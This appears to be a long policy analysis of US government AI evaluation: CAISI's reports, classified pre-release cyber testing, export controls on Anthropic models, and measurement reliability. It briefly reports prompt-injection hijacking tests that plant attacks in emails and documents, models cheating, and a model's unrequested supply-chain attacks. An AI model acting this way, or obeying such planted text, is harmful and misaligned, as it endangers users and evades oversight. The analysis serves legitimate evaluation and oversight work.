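In President Trump's AI Action Plan, the White House directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, which led to the DeepSeek report. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 continued that work. The reports include American models mainly for comparison. CAISI has also tested unreleased American models, but outsiders have seen little of that work. Even if each published report is accurate, readers therefore learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

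NIST reported that, in its test of political bias, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. An American agency has good reason to test for this, but the test could not detect a model that repeated another government's talking points, including those of the US government.

Even within this test, the choice of language can change the result. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. CAISI published both figures, but an official who wanted to alarm or reassure people could have quoted only the one that suited that purpose.

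It is harder to judge whether political incentives affect when results are published. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on December 12, four days after Trump announced the H200 decision. Evidence about the best Chinese model would have been useful to people arguing over that decision. One innocent explanation is that the report includes the model's downloads in its first month, which ended on December 6. CAISI could have released the capability scores earlier, but nothing suggests that anyone held them back for political reasons.

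The GLM-5.2 report has a cover date of July 8, 2026, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI was still changing it on July 17 or later. The administration had restricted CAISI's publications in June, and the delay could be due to an extra round of approval or to ordinary editing.

### Appointments and money

In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who gave a milder account, saying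 the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

The removal looks more like a response to the dispute with Anthropic than the enforcement of a conflict-of-interest rule. There is a reasonable argument for keeping a developer's former employees from running tests of its models, but it would apply equally to OpenAI, and the reported objection was only to Anthropic. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also used to work at OpenAI.

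Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as acting head of CAISI.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the office six months earlier. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

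In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff's new reporting arrangement was informal (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The administration also replaced Cairncross that month, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

This shows that a CAISI director who publishes something unwelcome has little protection, but not that anyone changed a test result. However, some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and money, and it is short of both.

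CAISI has about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press reports that UK AISI has eight times CAISI's funding, but it counts only the $10 million from Congress.

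A small budget can influence an evaluation office's results without anyone intending it, because spending less on elicitation tends to make models look less capable. It also makes the office more dependent on developers for access and on outside companies for tests.

CAISI's standing within the government is also weak. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence on the decisions to restrict Anthropic's newest models. In May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

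Transformer also compares how often developers credit the two institutes. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so the comparison is better evidence of public credit than of skill.

### Permission to test

Developers voluntarily give CAISI and UK AISI early access to closed models. A developer that disliked one report could therefore withhold its next model, or hand it over too late for a thorough test, without breaking any law.

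An evaluator in this position has a reason to be tactful. UK AISI's record suggests that the pressure is not overwhelming, since it has published cheating rates for several companies' models and told the public about GPT-6 Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks. But outsiders cannot count the findings that an evaluator softened or left out. The same problem applies to independent evaluators. For example, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

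The EU AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill, because it has had enforceable powers under the AI Act since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who can use the developer's service or examine the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

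The Act applies only to models on the European market, so a developer can delay an evaluation by launching elsewhere first. Regulators can also compel a company to hand over documents more easily than they can compel it to help. Evaluators often need advice from the people who built a model to elicit its capabilities well, and a company that expects a fine may have its lawyers answer every question.

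Some members of Congress want compulsory testing too. On November 10, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

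Under this bill, a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by withholding a model. But an understaffed reviewer would sometimes let models through because it ran out of time, so its budget would matter even more than it does now.

### A contractor with two kinds of customer

Scale AI, which developed DualChem with CAISI, builds tests for governments and private companies. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea for the partnership grew out of Scale's contacts with the office when it was new. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

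Scale signed a type of research agreement under which American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner, so Scale's reward has to come from elsewhere. Fenkell called DualChem a possible "blueprint" and spoke of giving the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity", which would presumably involve paid contracts.

A company in this position gains if its first test reveals a problem that calls for more tests. DualChem revealed such a problem. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. The finding may well be true, and it is important if so. But Scale could also benefit commercially from it, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

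Scale also has a reason not to embarrass AI developers, because its private customers have included some of them. In June 2025, four months after Scale and the government announced their agreement, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. Meta develops frontier models, so the government may compare all developers using a test written by a company that one of them partly owns.

The most practical risk is that developers could obtain the secret questions and use them to raise their scores, so Scale has to keep the questions away from staff who work for developers. The government could reduce this risk by holding the questions and running the tests itself, as NIST does on its general platform for held-out testing. Fenkell says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves Scale with a large part in writing the questions and scoring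 the answers.

### Interests that pull in different directions

Security agencies have reasons to exaggerate threats, since a serious threat justifies a larger budget and officials get more blame for missing an attack than for a false alarm. Trade and industry offices have reasons to play threats down, because restrictions reduce companies' sales. The Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, and some lawmakers told Transformer's sources that this could conflict with CAISI's work on safety.

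Intelligence agencies may have a third interest, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks could want to keep a model with strong hacking skills available for its own use, or to keep the model's best techniques out of a public report. The NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence, also decides which models the June 2026 order covers. No public evidence shows that its interest as a user has influenced those decisions, but they rest on classified tests, so such evidence would be hard to find.

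Offices do not always act as their interests would predict. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models over their offensive cyber capabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access to its models. The departments' missions alone would probably have led an observer to expect Commerce to resist restrictions and the Treasury to demand them.

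Officials may have personal interests as well. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry followed criticism that he had not acted sooner against Megaspeed, a data-centre company that officials suspected of smuggling chips. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

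With so many interests involved, a critic can find a motive for almost any result. The critic can say that the Commerce Department is promoting American products if CAISI reports that a Chinese model is weak, or that CAISI wants more money if it reports that the model is strong. An accusation of bias is therefore much more useful if the critic predicts the direction of the bias in advance, for example that Commerce will make Chinese models look worse than they are, because later reports can then support or undermine the claim.

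### The case for trusting CAISI's results

CAISI's later reports undermine that claim in several places. In September 2025, CAISI presented cost as one of the main advantages of American models. In May 2026, it made another cost comparison, this time between V4 Pro and an American model. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule selected the American model that was most competitive on price, and V4 Pro was still cheaper on most of the benchmarks.

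CAISI's December report found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had advanced the frontier for open-weight models. In CAISI's table, it beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks.

CAISI's July report fits even less well with Lutnick's warning about foreign AI. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on each model. The attacks were placed in emails, calendar events and documents and designed to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each task and route, CAISI used the attack that had worked best on that model in separate trials. None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Not all the results favored GLM-5.2, which also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models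 did.

These reports are also more careful than the 2025 statement. They give error bars and describe the test settings, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. The GLM-5.2 report lists Z.ai's claims alongside CAISI's comments and uses "probably" where the evidence isn't conclusive. CAISI's web pages on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro include no statement from the Secretary. Transformer writes that CAISI's staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

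Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry, but the article gives no example of either. The lack of examples is fairly reassuring about altered results when outsiders can check them. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it on a public benchmark, so publishing a false score would be risky. The lack of examples is less reassuring about CAISI's private hijacking test, which outsiders cannot repeat, and hardly reassuring about CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

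I think the evidence supports trusting the numbers in CAISI's reports more than politicians' descriptions of them. It gives much less reason to trust the choice of subjects. A department can let its scientists publish several findings that favour Chinese models and still decide to tell the public little about American ones. Even supporters of publication sometimes focus on Chinese models. In a letter of June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, partly because its research helps companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd (2026)).

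### Putting CAISI into law

CAISI has no permanent legal basis, so a future administration could close it or give it a different job. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

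The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire. According to Transformer, the figure was also low because a House rule keeps bills from exceeding a funding ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

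OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger inspector, but a federal testing office could make it easier to argue against separate state rules. Obernolte's original draft, written with Representative Lori Trahan, combined legal status for CAISI with limits on state AI laws.

The committee's bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move to any of these departments would replace Commerce's interests with another department's.

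Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. That would not by itself stop the White House from removing a director after four days or ordering reports only on Chinese models. Requiring CAISI to name its benchmarks and comparison models before testing, and to publish the results or publicly explain why not, would address more of the problems described here. This requirement would need an exception for details that could help an attacker.

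The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. Obernolte said then that it could become part of a combined package eligible for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

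## Classified tests and decisions on releasing models

CAISI has published several of its evaluations, but the government uses a secret test to decide which American models get an early government review. President Trump ordered the test on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, and gave the NSA's director final authority over the result. Since then the government has restricted one company's models and delayed another's. It has also written rules for reviewing models before release but refuses to publish them.

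### What the order requires

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a test and a framework for using it. The responsible officials are the Treasury Secretary, the NSA's director and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but don't have to give it a larger role.

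The classified test measures the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's score.

The framework is voluntary. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
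2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although press accounts often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public must then wait, and it does not specify what happens if the result is bad. According to Mondaq, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

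The NSA's role depends on an ambiguous sentence. The order mentions both the threshold and the designation of models, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take this to mean the director decides which models are covered. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), thinks the director also sets the threshold. Either reading fits the text, but under Liu's, the same official would set the threshold and decide which models it covers.

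The test concerns only cyber capability, so a model could be very dangerous in biology and still not be covered. The experts Rosen and O'Brien quote want the NSA to consider other fields too, and to include models that companies build only for internal use. The 30-day window would never open for an internal model, because its developer doesn't plan to release it to anyone.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the government kept its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

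### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such letters notify a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or letting any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them.

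The main events were:

- Early June: CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, according to Transformer.
- June 12: Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and disabled both models for all customers, as it announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- June 26: Anthropic enabled Mythos 5, the more powerful model, for a set of American organisations (Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).
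- June 30: The Commerce Department ended the restriction (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026)).
- July 1: Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

The legal restriction therefore lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's customers were without the model for 19 days. Sources that give different figures use different end dates.

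Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a bypass method, presumably a way around the models' safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models when he withdrew the controls. Diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who shouldn't have it.

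Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently had less influence. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

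### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Much less is known about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In its story on the lifting of Anthropic's restrictions, the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit the model to vetted partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reports that OpenAI did so for two weeks (De Mooy, 2026). Transformer writes that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, with CAISI again only marginally involved in the decision.

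CAISI was still testing frontier models at the time, and UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, so both probably had results. It is unclear whether the NSA had results yet, since the deadline for its classified test was still weeks away. No official appears to have publicly explained what the delay was for or what changed when it ended.

The framework was also unfinished, so there were no agreed rules on when the review began or what would justify extending it. OpenAI seems to have complied with a request that had no legal force. De Mooy suggests that developers concluded that resisting would harm them more than complying. If the request came after June 12, Anthropic's experience would have made that conclusion easy to reach.

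### Did the evaluations decide anything?

Test results probably explain why officials worried about these models, since they would have no reason to restrict a model that is bad at hacking. But the results do not explain the timing of the decisions. Anthropic's models were presumably as capable on June 30 as on June 12, so a capability score that justified the restriction on June 12 would also have justified it on June 30. The safeguards, the list of approved users, or Anthropic's promises may have changed. DW reported that the company would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. The balance of opinion in the White House may also have changed.

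There is no public evidence of a safeguards test showing that Anthropic had fixed the bypass. Such a test could still have been the decisive reason for lifting the restriction, and the technical meetings are compatible with this. The only evaluation that Lutnick cited was about diversion, which depends on who might get the models as well as on what the models can do. The department does not seem to have published that evaluation.

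The available evidence suggests that evaluations gave officials a reason to act and that negotiation determined the terms and timing. This fits Transformer's reporting on CAISI's limited influence. However, the evidence is thin and comes largely from reporting on private discussions, and an NSA assessment could have influenced decisions more than outsiders know.

### The framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026)). The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. It met several of them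 on August 4, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only potential participants would learn the details.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework leaves out open models. The exemption makes some sense for Chinese models, because their developers are unlikely to volunteer for review and CAISI can download and test the models after release. It makes less sense for American ones, because review before release is most useful for a model that nobody can recall afterwards.

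The NSA seems to want a broader programme. The order provides for 30 days' access only to covered models, but in late August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The NSA has a practical argument for wider access, because it cannot be sure that a model is below the threshold without testing it.

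### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued four agencies on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It sought a court order for the release of the unclassified material by September 30 (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*).

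The government answered on October 30 that it would withhold everything, all 60 pages. It had to supply an index describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Records | Pages | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
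| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

The messages about trusted partners in this index begin five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was approving early users of a covered model before it had finished the rules for doing so. The first message is from the day before Anthropic enabled Mythos 5 for some American organisations, which suggests that it concerned that model. The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists, so it appears that developers proposed the partners and officials approved them.

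The national security claim is open to question. That exemption protects only properly classified information, and the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In August, the official who spoke to Axios defended keeping the framework private by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified some or all of the document, or the official may have been speaking loosely. A judge could find out by reading the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

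Allen's claim that the process has no legal authority "of any kind" is too strong, since a president can tell agencies to run a voluntary programme. The complaint is stronger if companies can't really refuse to take part. The draft order is the only record the government listed on its legal authority.

### What CAISI may publish

In June, the administration also restricted CAISI's publications. The most specific account is a short article for investors dated June 9, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). It reports that Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. Testing and the agreements with developers continued.

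CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 still came out in July. Senator Budd's letter later that month suggests that reports on Chinese models were nonetheless at risk. In it, he defended CAISI's publications partly for their warnings about Chinese platforms, an argument he would hardly have needed if the instruction applied only to American models, which would otherwise be the simplest explanation for the report's release.

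The instruction more likely covered all advanced models, with officials later making an exception or relaxing it. An exception seems slightly more plausible than a relaxation, because Congress was still asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Nobody seems to have published the instruction, so this is a guess.

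Since June, CAISI has not publicly released a report devoted to any American frontier model, including the two at the centre of that month's decisions. But the Associated Press's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research was too broad. On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). Scale published DualChem later in October.

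### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton's priority is a system for reporting incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

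None of this gives the force a role in testing. Its report is supposed to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the force could still recommend such a role.

Its members met six technology companies on December 3 to discuss a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will choose its own auditor, so the audits may be useful but won't give the government or the public an independent measurement.

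### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that developers who saw the questions could train their models on them, as with any held-out test. Detailed results could also help an adversary. A foreign intelligence service could learn which model to steal and which systems to attack from a report that the model can break a certain kind of system. The names of trusted partners with early access are sensitive because they could also help an adversary choose targets. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. If they are vulnerable, a small bank with early access to the same model is probably an easier target.

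A Semafor columnist argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the American government a head start on new models, which could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but it weakens the claim that the process exists to protect the public, because an agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason to leave it unfixed.

The columnist also suspects that the government has little worth keeping secret, because private companies know more about AI safety than it does. If so, secrecy mostly protects the government from embarrassment.

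### The case for disclosure

Secret measurements are harder to correct. CAISI published the scores it used to estimate that China was eight months behind, so critics could question the estimate. If the NSA's test has a broken tool or too small a token budget, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and only a few people would be able to notice. Liu makes this point in the Federation of American Scientists article and adds that the danger is greater if the same official sets and applies the standard.

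Outsiders also cannot rule out favouritism, because the names of the organisations with early access and the criteria for choosing them are secret. The three companies that edited the draft compete with others that did not see it, and early access to a leading model is valuable to a bank or a security firm. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had access in August, with no published criteria, and calls the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but Collin Burns's removal from CAISI gives some grounds for suspicion.

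Customers also have a complaint. A hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening and was not told why or when access would return.

A warning can be hard to act on when its basis is secret. In early December the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, while a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah. There may be good reasons not to publish the discoveries, but a company deciding how quickly to replace its encryption can't tell from these statements whether it has months or years.

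The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The reasons for secrecy are strong for test questions and attack methods, weaker for the threshold, and very weak for the number of models reviewed and the length of each review. UK AISI has published how far Mythos Preview got through its simulated networks, so even some results seem safe to release.

### Public thresholds with secret tests

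De Mooy proposes that the government publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests classified. Export controls offer a precedent. For decades, officials kept their methods of assessment secret but published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a computer, so companies knew their obligations.

A manufacturer can calculate a chip's speed from its design, but a developer has to test a model to learn its cyber capability, and the result depends on the test. If the NSA announced a threshold of 50% on a test that nobody else could see, developers would learn almost nothing. The agency would have to describe the capability in words, such as the ability to take over a small company's network without human help, or name a public test whose scores tend to predict scores on the secret test.

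A public test would make some mistakes. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year and 4 of them exceed the secret threshold. A low cut-off on the public test might flag 10 models, including all 4, so 6 models would go through an unnecessary review. A higher cut-off might flag only 5 models and miss one of the 4. Missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, so the cut-off should be low. The NSA should also remain free to request models that score below the cut-off, in case a developer trains a model to score just under it.

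De Mooy also wants a time limit on each review, release by default if the limit passes, written reasons for any restriction, a right of appeal and annual statistics. Most of these measures would reveal little to an adversary. Release by default is the riskiest, because a short-staffed agency could miss a deadline and let a dangerous model through, although officials could still invoke another law. The right of appeal would probably need legislation to have any force, because Trump's order expressly creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

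### Assessment by federal research centres

In the Federation of American Scientists article, Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, while agencies would still make the final decision. These centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure buildings, staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity, and limits on outside work that keep them from depending on AI developers' money. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners.

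A second team with the right clearances could rerun the NSA's tests, try better ways of eliciting a model's capabilities and report any disagreement. This is a practical way to catch technical errors without publishing anything secret. But it would take time, and the window is only 30 days. One expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien says outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

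The proposal does less to prevent favouritism. Liu argues that the centres have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. That is true of their relations with developers, but they already work for the agencies that run the test. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also choose which centres take part. A centre that often contradicted its sponsor might worry about losing its next contract.

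Congress could deal with that problem by having its own auditors examine the process, as it did with the supercomputer rules in 1998. GAO found then that officials had never assessed the threat, and it did not need to design a better threshold to find this out. Auditors with clearances could similarly check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company and whether officials had test results before they restricted a model. They could publish their findings without revealing the test questions.

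## How government estimates compare with independent ones

Auditors with clearances could check whether officials followed their own rules, but they couldn't tell from the records whether a score was right. Checking a score requires a second team to measure the same model. Governments and outside groups have done this several times, and the results show how much a score depends on how each team ran the test.

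### What makes a measurement reliable

People who call a measurement reliable may mean any of four things:

- Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the same team repeats the same test in the same way.
- Validity is how well a test measures what its users think it measures.
- Calibration is how well an evaluator's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. About 95 of every 100 of its 95% intervals should contain the true value.
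- Accuracy is how close a result is to the true value.

A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is repeatable but inaccurate.

Agent tests with only a few attempts can give different results when repeated. Digital Today reported that in UK AISI's first evaluation of GPT-5.5, the model finished the simulated network "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. AISI later reported three of ten. A model with a true success rate of 25% would finish twice in ten attempts about 28% of the time and three times about 25% of the time, so the difference is not evidence that the model changed.

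Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published joint guidance on testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the intended ability) from external validity (whether the results carry over to real conditions). "The Last Ones" has reasonable construct validity as a test of multi-step hacking, but its lack of active defenders weakens its external validity. The institutes also warn that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour tasks that a machine can score easily.

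Accuracy is the hardest of the four to establish. Test scores are lower bounds on what a model can do, and nobody can try every elicitation method, so evaluators have no true value to compare their results with. A later test can show that an earlier score was too low by producing a higher one, but it cannot confirm that a score was right. Estimates of trends have the same problem. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

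A forecast of chip output is easier to judge because evidence becomes available after the year ends. For example, Huawei's 2025 revenue made it unlikely that the company had sold only 200,000 AI chips. Outsiders can also check the calibration of analysts who publish many such forecasts.

### Two teams, one model

The first joint test by several institutes took place in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public benchmarks to compare their methods.

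All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, after showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code, read each other's records and found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%. Its staff might never have suspected a fault without the other two results.

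The second difference came from prompting, not from a mistake. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British team gave basic instructions and measured 73.3 ± 0.4. The American team spent time improving its prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning and measured 82.7 ± 0.3. The gap is almost 19 times the combined error. The error bars cover only chance variation under one method, so they don't show how much another competent team's result might differ.

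The American score is the better estimate of what the model can do, unless the team tuned its prompt too closely to this benchmark. The British score may be closer to what a casual user gets. According to the network's 2026 guidance, evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way, but may adapt the prompts if they want each model's best performance.

Institutes' results have also differed from their own earlier ones. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24%. If both scores have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, the gap is about twice the combined standard error. Chance could explain the gap, but a small change in the set-up seems more likely. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it ranks above GLM-5.2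 with either score.

| Model and test | Results | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" | UK AISI: 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Chance |
| GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | CAISI: 21.4%; CAISI with UK AISI: 24% | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GSM8K | Singapore: 89.9%; US: 96.4% | Answer extraction and text limits |
| Llama 3.1 405B, SQuAD2.0 | UK: 73.3; US: 82.7 | Prompts |

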